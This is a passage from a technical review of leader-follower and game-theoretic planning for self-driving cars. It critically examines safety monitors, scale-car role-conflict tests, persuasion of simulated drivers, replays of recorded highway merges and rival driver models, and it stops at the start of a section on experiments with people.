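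The 1% limit is weaker than it sounds because the planner uses the risk at the riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole path. A path with ten independent moments of 1% risk each would pass the check, although its total risk is about 9.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, estimate β and the person's goal together, then simulate many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. Their method makes this kind of prediction 125 times a second, about 300 times the speed of an equivalent calculation on an ordinary processor. They demonstrated it on a robot moving among several people, and say earlier demonstrations used slow-moving robots and at most two people.

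A person's actions in this model still depend only on where the person is and wants to go. That simplification is reasonable for a shop or a care home, where a robot can keep out of the way. But in a merge it would cause the problem that Tian and colleagues found when they removed the game, and faster predictions would not help.

### A replay of 200 recorded encounters

Tian and colleagues also applied both monitors to 200 pairs of cars from recorded traffic. They labelled one car in each pair as the robot and replayed both recordings, so neither car could respond to the monitor. At every moment they computed the full unsafe set, the adaptive one, and a third that covers only the range of controls the human driver used over the following two seconds. This third set is the smallest their method could give without leaving out something the driver did, but a monitor on the road could not compute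 it because that requires knowing the future.

Tian and colleagues measured how much more area each monitor's set covered than this minimum, and the share of encounters in which the recorded cars entered the set. Both figures were clearly lower for the adaptive monitor than for the full one. The recorded drivers still entered the adaptive set in some encounters, and Tian and colleagues found that even the minimum set was more cautious than real drivers are. They attribute this to how they construct the bounds and to the assumption that the human driver is a pursuer.

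The replay is good evidence that the adaptive monitor would raise fewer alarms in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Tian and colleagues argue that the monitor remains protective because its set is, on average, larger than the minimum. But a set that is large enough on average can still be too small at some moments, and safety depends on those moments.

A larger set can also cover the wrong actions. Suppose the monitor's predicted range of accelerations is −3 to 0 metres per second squared, and the driver's actual range is −0.5 to +1. The predicted range is twice as wide but leaves out the positive accelerations, which could cause a crash. The 200 pairs also come from the same collection of recordings that Tian and colleagues used to learn the human reward function, so the replay is not a fully independent test of their model.

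### Noticing the misfit in time

An unsafe set computed with narrower bounds protects the robot car only while the driver stays within those bounds. When the driver exceeds them, the monitor can widen the set, but the robot car may already be inside it. In the invented example, suppose the unsafe gap has shrunk to 1 metre and the planner has moved the robot car into a position 5 metres ahead of the driver. The driver then speeds up at 4 metres per second squared. The unsafe gap returns to 8 metres and the monitor takes over immediately, but the cars collide after 1.4 seconds even though the robot car accelerates as hard as it can. The full monitor would not have allowed a gap of 5 metres.

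(The full monitor's guarantee has a limit too, because it covers only two seconds. A gap of 10 metres is outside the unsafe set in the example, but if both cars accelerate as hard as they can, the driver hits the robot car after about 2.3 seconds.)

Two scenes in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* show the value of early detection. The paper's monitor uses forecasts from a neural network called Trajectron++ instead of a game, and widens the predicted range of controls when the other driver departs from the forecasts. It then computes everywhere that driver could go in the next three seconds. This forward calculation tends to be more cautious than the pursuit game because it ignores the robot car's ability to react.

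In the first scene, a human driver starts a U-turn from the right-hand lane while the robot car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the confidence check, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without the check, it detected the danger only 10 metres before the line. Stopping from that speed takes 22 metres even when braking at 10 metres per second squared, so the robot car stopped in the middle of the intersection and hit the other car. In the second scene, a driver failed to yield at a stop sign. The detection distances were 48 metres with the check and 6 metres without it, and again the robot car crashed only without the check.

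In the U-turn, the check gained the robot car two seconds. The two scenes can't show how often the check would gain time, because the researchers picked situations that the neural network was likely to get wrong and tuned the lowest confidence value by hand until both scenes ended safely.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate the bounds directly from each driver's observed accelerations, without roles or rewards. They draw the smallest ellipse that contains an initial guess and all the accelerations seen so far. The ellipse grows when a new acceleration falls outside it. The planner always prepares a backup path that avoids everywhere the driver could reach with accelerations inside the ellipse. Yang and colleagues report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulations and in experiments with real vehicles.

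This approach can't mistake a distracted driver for a leader, because it doesn't model anyone as a leader. But the ellipse never shrinks. Yang and colleagues note that the initial guess must include the worst-case controls to cover the worst case, but then the planner has nothing left to learn and is as cautious as the full monitor. With a smaller initial guess, the ellipse grows only after the driver has done something unexpected.

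### Planning for what the robot car will learn

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier safety methods for assuming that the robot learns nothing new about the person during the period they analyse. The adaptive monitor has this limitation because it uses one set of bounds for the whole two seconds. Hu and colleagues add the robot's probabilities to the state x in the pursuit game, so the calculation covers how the cars and people could move and how the robot's estimate would change as they did. The human player in this game may also deceive the robot, for example by acting ambiguously until it is too late for the robot to respond.

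In the paper's example, a robot car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move much faster. The calculation ignores a type while its probability is below a threshold, here 20%, and includes it again if the probability rises back above the threshold. The guarantee therefore depends on the paper's "inference hypothesis" that the person never does something that only a type below the threshold would do.

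Each policy ran in 1,000 simulated trials. When the person kept to the hypothesis, neither policy failed, and the learning policy took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the worst-case policy. When the person could act like types with a probability as low as 5%, the learning policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the worst-case policy still never failed.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measures how much safety depends on this hypothesis in a larger version of the same problem. The state has 18 numbers, too many for an exact solution, so a neural network approximates the solution. The simulated person follows a policy trained to exploit the robot car. The person acted outside the inferred bounds in 475 of 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 (71%) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe.

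A worst-case monitor, which also had to rely on a neural network here, was less safe than the monitor that used the robot's estimates. In a separate set of 1,000 trials, it kept the robot car safe in 77.7% and let it finish in 37.6%, compared with 94.3% and 99.8% for the other monitor. The full monitor's perfect record in smaller problems may therefore not carry over to traffic with many cars, where an exact calculation is infeasible.

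Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the person is likely to stay within the inferred bounds. If not, the robot car uses a more cautious monitor or hands control to a human. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting situations, and unsafe trials fell from 438 to 107 out of 20,000. A statistical method called conformal prediction converts these counts into a certified safety level, which rose from 97.34% to 99.21%. In 101 of the 107 remaining failures, the person had again gone outside the inferred bounds.

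*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) sets the safety margin by simulating interactions in advance and choosing a margin that keeps the expected prediction error below a chosen limit. The simulated people follow a given model, so how well the margin works with real people depends on how closely they match that model.

Similarly, the certificate in Hu's work applies only to encounters like the simulated ones, in which the person follows the same policy, and it assumes that the robot's actions do not change the mix of encounters. Hu warns that the certificate may not hold when the robot strongly influences how the other person behaves. A robot car has this kind of influence when it merges by getting a human driver to make room.

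## Simulated and scale-car tests in which the roles clash

A self-driving car programmed to assume that other cars will yield may meet another programmed the same way. Kataria, Yan and Liu tested such encounters in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, first in simulation and then with small physical cars. Two cars, neither driven by a person, approached a crossing along fixed straight paths and could change only their speed. One used a game-theoretic controller, and the other either used one too or followed a preset pattern of speeds.

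### How the controllers choose

Each controller uses a short list of possible accelerations for both cars and predicts the next 1.5 seconds for every combination. It then adds up penalties for missing the desired speed, accelerating or braking hard, and coming too close to the other car.

The engineer sets the Stackelberg controller's role. As follower, the controller responds to the action it calculates a leader would take rather than to what the other car actually does.

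The Nash controller picks the pair of accelerations with the lowest total cost, without assigning a leader or follower. It counts the cost of closeness once for the pair. The method comes from *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) and guarantees that the chosen pair is a pure Nash equilibrium.

The physical cars were one-tenth-scale QCar 2s, which carry a depth camera, a laser scanner and wheel sensors. An onboard computer repeated the calculation 100 times a second. Each calculation took at most 0.76 milliseconds of the 10 available, so computing time was not an obstacle with two cars.

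### Results for each pair of roles

| Robot car and other car | Simulation | Scale cars |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower, level start | Leader passes first | Leader passes first |
| Leader and leader | Other car yields, according to the study | Collision |
| Follower and follower | Not tested | Both stop |
| Nash and Nash, level start | Both stop | Both stop |
| Nash and Nash, one car with an advantage | One car passes first | One car passes first |

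The Stackelberg results on the scale cars match the four role combinations in the merging table. When both cars are followers, each stops because it calculates that the other, as leader, will go. They stay stopped because repeating the calculation gives the same answer while neither car moves.

The Nash standstill is more surprising, because "both yield" is not an equilibrium in the merging table. It can be an equilibrium here if the penalty for closeness is so large that neither car gains by moving. The search method could also produce a standstill, because the controller keeps the first pair of accelerations it finds when several have the same total cost. When the cars start level, "I go, you wait" has the same total cost as "I wait, you go", so two identical controllers would each choose whichever of their own actions is listed first. Both cars would wait if that action is braking and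 go if it is accelerating. The scale cars also stood still, but exact ties should be rare with real sensors, so the closeness penalty is the likelier explanation for their standstill.

A small difference in starting speed or distance was enough to settle which car went first. In simulation, the robot car started at 0.4 metres per second and the other car at rest. On the physical track, one car started 1.2 metres from the crossing and the other 1 metre.

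### Whether the simulated leaders really avoided a crash

Kataria and colleagues describe the simulated encounter between two leaders as safe, with the other car slowing to a halt and the robot car passing. They attribute the collision between the scale cars to noisy sensor estimates of position and speed, which can change the action a controller selects.

Their table of simulation results contradicts this account, listing a minimum distance of 0.023 metres (2.3 centimetres) between the cars' centres in the two-leader case. The maker's specification, Quanser's *QCar 2*, gives the car's length as 39 centimetres and its width as 21. Two of these cars side by side touch when their centres are 21 centimetres apart, so at 2.3 centimetres their bodies would overlap, either almost completely or in a cross. In the leader-follower run from a level start, the minimum distance was 1.262 metres.

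The simulation tracks only the cars' positions and speeds, so two cars can drive through each other and carry on. One could then stop and appear to have yielded. The robot car's average speed was 0.375 metres per second, the same as when it led and the other car followed, so it seems to have driven as if the way were clear.

The figure is also an average over 100 trials. Distances can't be negative, so an average this low means the centres came within 21 centimetres of each other in at least 89 trials. The number could be a mistake in the table, but if it is right, the simulated leaders collided too, and the study provides no evidence that this role conflict is safe in simulation.

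In that case, the simulation and hardware results do not differ, so there is no gap for sensing error to explain. Two leaders that start level can crash even with perfect sensors, because each correctly sees that the other still has room to stop and wrongly predicts that it will. Better sensors alone would therefore not prevent the potentially dangerous behaviour that Geary and colleagues attribute to role conflict. The cars would need compatible roles, or a safety monitor like the one Tian and colleagues tested. Kataria and colleagues conclude that their Stackelberg controller needs consistent roles to be safe on physical cars.

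Even if the table is wrong and the simulated cars stayed apart, the scale-car tests differed from the simulation in more than sensing. The scale cars began 1 metre from the crossing. In the simulated Nash run from a level start, the cars' centres never came closer than 2.804 metres, which puts each car about 2 metres from the middle if the roads meet at right angles. The scale cars therefore seem to have started closer to the crossing than those simulated cars ever got, with less room to resolve a conflict. Adding realistic sensor noise to the simulation, with the same starting distances, would test the sensing explanation directly.

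The study also reports little from the scale cars, giving only a description and computing times for each case, with no distances. At 0.4 metres per second, a QCar 2 covers about one car length per second, which for a full-sized car would be roughly 17 kilometres per hour. The collision is good evidence that this software can fail when both cars lead, but we can infer little from it about how often a robot car would hit a human leader, who might brake at the last moment or might not be looking.

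Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, describe leader and follower labels as baseless when the players don't coordinate their roles. Their simulated races pair four kinds of planner in all 16 combinations: a leader, a follower, a Nash player and one that assumes the opponent's velocity stays constant. A separate rule makes the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision, or both cars if they are roughly level. This rule helps determine which car brakes, but it helps least when the cars start level, as the two leaders did at the crossing.

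### Cars that hold their speed or brake unexpectedly

Kataria and colleagues also tested the robot car against cars that played no game. In one case, the other car held a constant speed and ignored the robot car, which started from rest. The robot car gave way both in simulation and on the track, whether it used the Nash controller or acted as a Stackelberg leader.

The leader role doesn't oblige a car to go first, so a leader can give way. It compares its options, and if the follower is already moving quickly towards the crossing, going may leave the two cars too close even after the follower's best response. Waiting is then the better option. In simulation, the leader also gave way when it started at rest and the follower started at 0.3 metres per second.

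The controller still predicted that the other car would choose its best reply, so this doesn't mean that it recognised a driver who wasn't responding. If that car had been further back at the same speed, a sensible follower would have had time to stop, and the leader would probably have gone first. The tests don't show whether it would have noticed in time that the other car wasn't slowing down. This version of the constant-speed case is more dangerous and closer to what happens when a distracted driver approaches a merge.

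In the other case, a car approached fast and then braked. On the scale cars, the robot car moved off as leader once the crossing was clear, but stayed stopped as follower or with the Nash controller. The follower's behaviour fits the way it calculates, because it was still responding to what a leader ought to do even though the other car had slowed. Here the wrong role held the car up but did not make it less safe. In simulation, the Nash controller did update its decision after the other car slowed, so simulation and hardware differed here too.

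### Nash and Stackelberg games when other cars break the rules

*Nash or Stackelberg? A Comparative Study for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Bateman, Xin, Tseng and Liu, 2024) compared the two kinds of game at an intersection on safety, travel efficiency and computing time. According to Kataria and colleagues, whose team includes one of the same researchers, the comparison showed that a Nash game covering all the cars at once may be more robust than a set of two-car games when traffic rules are broken. However, the Nash game requires more computation as the number of cars grows.

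Separate two-car games also ignore how other cars affect each pair, so Nash's advantage over Stackelberg might come more from the number of cars in the game than from the type of equilibrium.

The Nash controller doesn't rely on the other driver accepting a leader or follower role, which helps when that driver ignores right of way. But it still assumes that every car minimises its own cost, and it has no special protection against a driver who isn't paying attention.

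The scale-car tests never involved more than two cars, so the times measured in them don't show whether a planner could solve a Nash game for every car at a busy junction.

### Persuading a simulated driver to yield

Two drivers who both act as leaders can avoid a collision if one persuades the other to follow. He and colleagues tested this with their planner, which models the human driver's role as changing in response to the robot car's driving. The robot car started 20 metres from the point where the two paths crossed, travelling at 4 metres per second. The simulated driver's starting distance and speed differed from these at random by up to 5 metres and 1 metre per second. The first car to reach a line 6.5 metres before the crossing point gained right of way.

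For comparison, He and colleagues also tested the robot car with an ordinary leader-follower controller, using 1,000 runs for each starting role. The car reached the line first in 97.9% of encounters with drivers who began as followers, but in none with drivers who began as leaders. With the persuasive planner, it reached the line first in 87.8% of encounters with leaders. The improvement is large partly because the ordinary controller always began in the opposite role to the driver, so it started by yielding to leaders.

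The next table shows some results when the planner misjudged p_a, the probability that a driver in the wrong role will switch when reconsidering that role. Each row covers another 1,000 runs.

| Driver's first role | True p_a | p_a assumed by planner | Robot car arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 1 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |
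| Follower | 1 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 0.3 | 1 | 96.6% |
| Follower | 1 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

The sudden drop between 0.98 and 0.95 comes from a safety limit. The planner accepts a path only if it predicts at least a 98% chance of staying 7.5 metres from the other car. Suppose the planner's estimate is that the driver is certainly a leader at present. With p_a set to 0.95, a path that depends on the driver switching has a predicted 5% chance of failing, so the planner rejects it. With p_a set to 0.98, the predicted chance of failure is 2%, which is just within the limit.

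Persuading leaders therefore works only when the planner's estimate of the chance of success is close to 100%. An engineer would need to see 149 drivers in a row give way to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 98%. With a lower estimate, the planner would stop trying to persuade leaders.

It would also let many drivers go first who were ready to yield. When the planner assumed that p_a was 0.70, the robot car went first in only 1.2% of encounters with followers, far less often than with the ordinary controller, probably because it held back until it was surer of the driver's role. The simulated driver took this as a sign that the robot car was a follower and became the leader.

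None of the runs ended in a collision or a breach of the safety distance, even when the planner's estimate of p_a was much too high. But even the lowest true value tested, 0.3, describes a driver who will probably give up the lead. A driver who reconsiders ten times, with a 30% chance of switching each time, has a 97% chance of having switched by the end. The tests by He and colleagues did not include a driver with a p_a of 0, who would remain a leader however the robot car behaved.

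More fundamentally, they built the simulated driver to be persuadable, since it tends to take the role opposite to the robot car's. The results show that the planner can influence such a driver, but not that people respond this way. A person might read the robot car's approach as a challenge and speed up, or might not notice it. They leave comparisons with planners that don't try to persuade to future work.

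They also don't test what happens when the same driver meets such cars repeatedly. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, argue that influence based on Stackelberg games tends to fade over repeated encounters and can lead people to drive more recklessly. If a robot car always nudges forward, for example, drivers learn that they can't tell from the nudge whether it will go.

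They instead have the robot car commit publicly to a signalling rule, which sets how often it nudges forward when it intends to go and when it intends to stop. They also give each driver a trust level θ, from 0 (the driver ignores the signal) to 1 (the driver fully updates their belief).

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot car will go. Driving on without checking scores −2 if the robot car goes and 1 if it stops, while waiting for a clear road scores 0 if it goes and −1 if it stops. The driver will therefore drive on unless they put the chance that it will go at 50% or more. If the robot car nudges forward only when it intends to go, a nudge raises the driver's estimate to 0.2 + 0.8θ, where θ is the driver's trust level. A driver with a trust level below 0.375 will drive on whatever the robot car signals.

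Peng and colleagues report that their method eliminated collisions in simulation, but they assume that the robot car is given the driver's trust level and that this level stays fixed during the encounter. A real robot car would have to estimate the level, and it may have only a few seconds of the driver's behavior to use.

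## Tests against recorded traffic

The drivers in the simulations and scale-car tests all followed rules that a researcher had written. Researchers also use recordings of real traffic, where drivers followed no such rules, to test whether a planner that assumes a leader-follower game can get through that traffic and whether the game predicts what the drivers did.

### Cars that play the planner's game

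In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Kaiwen Liu and colleagues put their forced-merge planner through two easier tests before testing it against real traffic. In all the tests, the robot car begins by edging towards the lane marking with its turn signal on, and the researchers assume that nearby drivers know it is trying to merge.

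The first test had three simulated cars in the target lane, each programmed as a leader or a max-min follower in the planner's own game. The planner initially gave each role a 50% probability. Its safety setting, ε, was 0.1, so it could accept a plan with up to a 10% calculated chance of an unsafe outcome.

When all three cars were leaders, the robot car slowed down after one second and merged behind them. When all three were followers, the robot car sped up and merged ahead of them. With one leader at the front and two followers behind, it took the gap behind the leader. With two leaders and then a follower, it took the gap in front of the follower. The planner identified the roles correctly in each run, but these drivers behaved exactly as its model predicted.

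### Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model

Liu and colleagues then ran the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule with no reward function and no roles. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap d to the car it is following, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = A [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d\*/d)²]

d\* = d₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

The term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces the acceleration as the car nears the driver's desired speed, v₀. The term (d\*/d)² makes the car brake when the gap d is much shorter than d\*, the gap the driver wants. d\* is the sum of a minimum distance d₀, the distance the car covers in the driver's preferred time headway T, and an allowance for closing speed. A is the maximum acceleration, and B is a comfortable rate of braking.

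Liu and colleagues set v₀ to 32 metres per second, d₀ to 2 metres, and A and B to 4 and 3 metres per second squared. They varied T between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds to represent bolder and more cautious drivers. At a steady 20 metres per second, a driver settles about 13 metres behind the car in front when T is 0.5 seconds and about 35 metres behind when T is 1.5 seconds.

The rule cannot represent a decision to give way, so the researchers simulated a yielding driver by making that car follow the robot car instead of the traffic ahead. When the front or middle car yielded, the planner classified it as a probable follower and merged in front of it. When nobody yielded and all three drivers kept a headway of 0.5 seconds, the planner classified them all as probable leaders and merged behind them.

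As before, nobody yielded in the fourth run, but all three drivers kept a headway of 1.5 seconds. The planner classified the middle driver as a follower because of this caution, and the robot car merged in front of that driver. The label was wrong, since the driver had not decided to let the robot car in, but the merge still succeeded, probably because the gap was wide. The planner's role estimate in effect measured how much room the driver left. A harder case would be a driver who leaves a wide gap and then closes it when the robot car starts to move over.

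### 198 merges on US Highway 101

The final test used recordings that the US Federal Highway Administration collected on US Highway 101. They cover about 6,000 vehicles over 30 minutes as the morning rush hour built up, with positions every tenth of a second. Liu and colleagues smoothed the positions, which came from video and were noisy. For each car that had merged onto the highway, they had the planner drive that car while all the others followed their recorded paths. The planner modeled up to three cars in the target lane as players in the game and the rest as holding their speed.

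| Time | Merges | Succeeded | Failed to merge | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50 to 8:05 | 119 | 116 | 2 | 1 |
| 8:05 to 8:20 | 79 | 77 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 198 | 193 | 4 | 1 |

The success rate was 97.5%. In one successful merge, both the planner and the original driver first tried to get ahead of a truck, then slowed down and merged behind it. On a desktop computer, the planner took an average of 0.26 seconds to choose a path.

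Liu and colleagues give two main reasons for the five failures. In some cases the planner couldn't estimate the other drivers' intentions with enough confidence, so it drove cautiously to avoid a collision. In others the traffic was too dense for the planner to enter the lane with a safe margin. These reasons explain why a car might run out of ramp, but they don't explain the collision well, because a planner that finds no safe path should stay out of the lane.

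A person had completed every one of these merges. The other cars repeat their recorded paths exactly, so the path that person drove is still free of collisions in the replay. The planner therefore always had a way to merge without a collision, though perhaps not with the margins it required. One collision in 198 merges is also too few to measure the risk, since the true rate in tests like this one could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

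### A safety probability with only two kinds of driver

Before accepting a plan, the forced-merge planner calculates the probability that the plan is safe with respect to each nearby car:

P(safe) = P(leader) × S_leader + P(follower) × S_follower

S_leader is 1 if the plan stays safe throughout when the other car drives as the game predicts for a leader, and 0 otherwise. S_follower is the same for a follower. The two role probabilities add up to 1, so a plan that is safe against both predicted paths gets a safety probability of 100%.

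This sum has no term for a driver who fits neither role. Suppose that one driver in 20 is looking at a phone near the end of the ramp and will keep the same speed, while the game predicts that both leaders and followers will slow down. The planner calculates a 100% chance of safety when the true chance is 95%. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the calculated chance of failure is already zero.

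The sum can also miss a driver who does fit one of the roles. The role estimate allows for random error, but the safety check leaves it out and uses one exact path per role. A follower who brakes half a second later than predicted is covered only if the required distance between the cars is large enough.

### Why replayed cars are a weak test

Liu and colleagues point out that the recorded cars do not respond to the planner's actions. Some of the recorded drivers were responding to the person the planner replaced.

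Suppose a recorded driver slowed to let another person merge. When a robot car takes that person's place in the replay, the gap opens whatever the robot car does. The planner detects the driver slowing, raises its estimate of the probability that the driver is a follower, and merges. The test counts this as a success, even though the robot car didn't influence the driver. A live driver might not have made room for a car that hung back or approached differently.

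A test against recorded traffic also leaves out the influence the planner would have had on other drivers. A driver who would have made room for the robot car may have had no reason to do so in the recording, so the gap stays closed however clearly the robot car signals.

Replay also doesn't reproduce the consequences of a planner's wrong assumptions about its influence on other drivers, because the recorded cars don't react to it. If the planner starts to move over because it predicts that a driver will yield, the recorded car continues at its recorded speed, and the planner can detect this and back out. A live driver might have sped up to defend the gap, or braked so hard that the car behind ran into them. But a live driver might also have prevented the one recorded collision by braking. For both reasons, the 97.5% could be too high or too low for live traffic. The replay of 200 pairs of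 cars by Tian and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Fitting rival models to one intersection

The second use of recordings is to test the driver model itself, since a planner can succeed with a poor model if it keeps enough distance. Yoo and Langari's simulated merges can't test the model, because their own game generated the merging driver's decisions. The model also needs to be compared with rival models, since several of them may be consistent with a driver yielding.

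In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted 25 models to the same drivers, who were turning left or right at a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. A drone recorded 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians there. In the models, a new game starts every second and covers the next five seconds. Each driver chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting for oncoming traffic, and then a path for carrying it out.

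Twenty of the models use level-k reasoning, in which players think a fixed number of steps ahead. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) defines a level-0 player as one who ignores what the others will decide. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response, and a level-2 player does the same but assumes that everyone else is level-1. In the merging table, a level-0 driver who guards against the worst outcome will yield. A level-1 driver goes because they expect the other driver to yield, and a level-2 driver yields because they expect the other driver to go.

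Li and colleagues note that level-k models define no leader or follower, but the max-min follower in their game makes the same choice as this cautious level-0 driver, and their leader makes the same choice as a level-1 driver responding to that level-0 driver. So although Sarkar and Czarnecki didn't fit a Stackelberg game, some of their level-k models are closely related to the game in the forced-merge planner.

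Ten of the 25 models contain only level-0 drivers, who consider either the best or the worst that could happen to them. Another ten combine level-0 and level-1 drivers, with a fitted split close to half and half. The remaining five assume that drivers play a pure Nash equilibrium. All 25 include random errors, governed by a precision parameter that works like β. The models also differ in the paths a driver imagines for the other cars. Some use one typical path per manoeuvre, while others add either extreme versions or random variations of it.

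Sarkar and Czarnecki compared the models in several ways:

- **Precision:** A higher value means that drivers' choices were closer to the model's solution. The highest came from a Nash model that includes extreme paths.
- **Fit:** They used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for extra parameters. Lower is better, and the two Nash models with extreme paths came first, at −267.6 and −264.0.
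- **Prediction:** They fitted each model to 75% of the data and predicted the rest, 30 times over. Nash models did best here too, with one exception. The Nash model with a single typical path predicted worst of all 25.

They conclude that a noisy Nash equilibrium best describes which manoeuvre drivers choose, but that a planner with time to consider only one path per manoeuvre should use a level-k model.

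The error measure favours the Nash models, however, because it compares a driver's action with the nearest equilibrium. The merging table has an equilibrium for each action, so going and yielding would both count as error-free. The precision estimates depend directly on these errors, and the fit scores appear to as well. Prediction is a fairer test, because a model that allows both actions has to divide its probability between them.

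No model was best in every situation, and precision varied more between situations than between models. A level-0 model, in which no driver reasons about the others, had the highest precision for drivers on aggressive paths. Sarkar and Czarnecki chose the weights in the reward function themselves instead of learning them from the data. Their results come from one intersection, where traffic lights do much to determine who goes first, whereas a ramp has no lights to do this.

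Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, object that Stackelberg models require both drivers to agree on who leads. They also warn that the precision parameter can become a catch-all, because a low value may only mean that the driver has little preference between the options or is balancing several aims.

Their alternative is a richer level-0 driver with two modes. An accommodating driver waits if they find waiting safe enough, and otherwise proceeds. A non-accommodating driver proceeds if they find that safe enough, and otherwise waits. They tested this model on two large sets of recordings and consider it well suited to describing level-0 behaviour. To an observer, the two modes look much like follower and leader, although a driver in either mode doesn't think about what the other driver wants. A driver who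 keeps going past a merging car may therefore fit the leader model without counting on anyone to respond.

### Who changes speed first

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* that it is ambiguous who leads and who follows on a real road. Their game drops these roles, and each side gradually shifts towards the choice that has had the higher payoff. The roles were meant to determine which equilibrium the drivers reach. Without them, the outcome in the merging table depends on where the drivers start, because both pure equilibria are stable under this process.

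In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for leader and follower roles directly in the recordings. They extracted 11,879 encounters from six datasets, including 3,296 merges, and kept only those in which at least one driver's speed changed markedly. For each car, they found when its speed began to differ from the speed expected from the road layout by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an encounter concurrent if the two cars' changes came within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if one clearly came first.

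Between 44% and 59% of merges were concurrent, depending on the dataset, and between 34% and 48% were sequential. In most of the rest, only one car changed speed. The order in sequential merges usually lasted, with at most one reversal in 81% to 97% of them. Li, Nie and colleagues take this as support for using simultaneous games in some encounters and leader-follower games in others. They add that how drivers make decisions can't be inferred from timing alone.

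The order in which drivers change speed is an unreliable guide to their roles. A driver who slows early to let someone in changes speed first but is the follower in the game. If a leader holds a steady speed and the other driver slows, only one car changes speed, so the encounter doesn't count as sequential, even though the roles are very clear.

The study also reports that the second car responded to the first in only about 41% of the cases it could assess. In the other 59%, the second car had already changed speed beforehand. The calculation leaves out cars that never responded. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quick for a driver to notice another car's change of speed and act on it. In many of these pairs, both drivers may have been reacting to the same thing, such as a queue ahead, or one may have anticipated the other's move.

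### Predictors that learn who influences whom

Many current predictors don't use a game model and learn from recordings how cars move together. Of these, M2I (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to using leader and follower roles. It labels one car in a pair as the influencer and the other as the reactor, forecasts the influencer's path on its own, and then forecasts the reactor's path given that forecast. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) contrasts this with networks such as Scene Transformer, which forecast all the cars together without assigning roles.

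*SSL-Interactions* (2024) points out that M2I has to predict the influencer and reactor labels while in use, which may add noise and work poorly with many cars. *FJMP* (2022) extends M2I's approach to chains of influencers and reactors. In one of its examples, the network correctly identifies a passing car as the influencer and a left-turning car as the reactor, while a version without these links predicts an overly cautious turn. In other examples, the network gets the labels right but the influencer's path wrong, and the error carries over to the reactor's forecast.

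Other networks take the robot car's plan as input and forecast how nearby drivers would respond. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes several of these and proposes one that needs only a rough plan, such as "turn left". Like world models, these networks have no stated roles or rewards. The objection is that their forecasts may reflect correlation rather than influence.

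Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters, 60 drivers had decided to make room before the merging car moved. The person merging could see this intention and went in 54 of those cases, but in only 2 of the other 40. Drivers therefore made room in 54 of the 56 recorded merges, or 96%. A network trained on these merges would predict a 96% chance of yielding whenever the robot car goes. This exceeds the 92% threshold from the merging table, so the robot car would go, with an expected payoff of 3.1. But if it went every time and no driver changed their mind, only 60% would make room, and its average payoff would be −5.6.

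The network would do better if its input included the early signs that the merging driver saw, such as a slight drop in speed. It can't correct for signs missing from the recordings, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights. The influencer label doesn't solve the problem either. The probability of two paths together equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, whichever car's path is taken first. With perfect forecasts, swapping the labels would therefore leave the joint prediction unchanged.

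Chen and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, divide social influence into two stages. Their network first constructs a path that anticipates what the other cars will do, then adds a local reaction. It learns the reaction from the difference between this path and a forecast that uses the full context, so "reaction" here does not mean a response that anyone observed.

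Replaying recorded traffic can't show that an estimate of one driver's influence on another is wrong. The most direct check is to have a merging car go or wait at random, regardless of what the other driver seems about to do, and compare how drivers respond. Recordings of ordinary traffic don't provide this check because people don't choose at random whether to go or wait.

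## Experiments with people

To learn whether people give way when a leader-follower planner predicts they will, researchers have to test the planner with real drivers. Recorded drivers weren't reacting to the robot car, and simulated drivers react only as programmed. In nearly all of these experiments, people drive in a simulator.

### Ten drivers and a car that tried to move them

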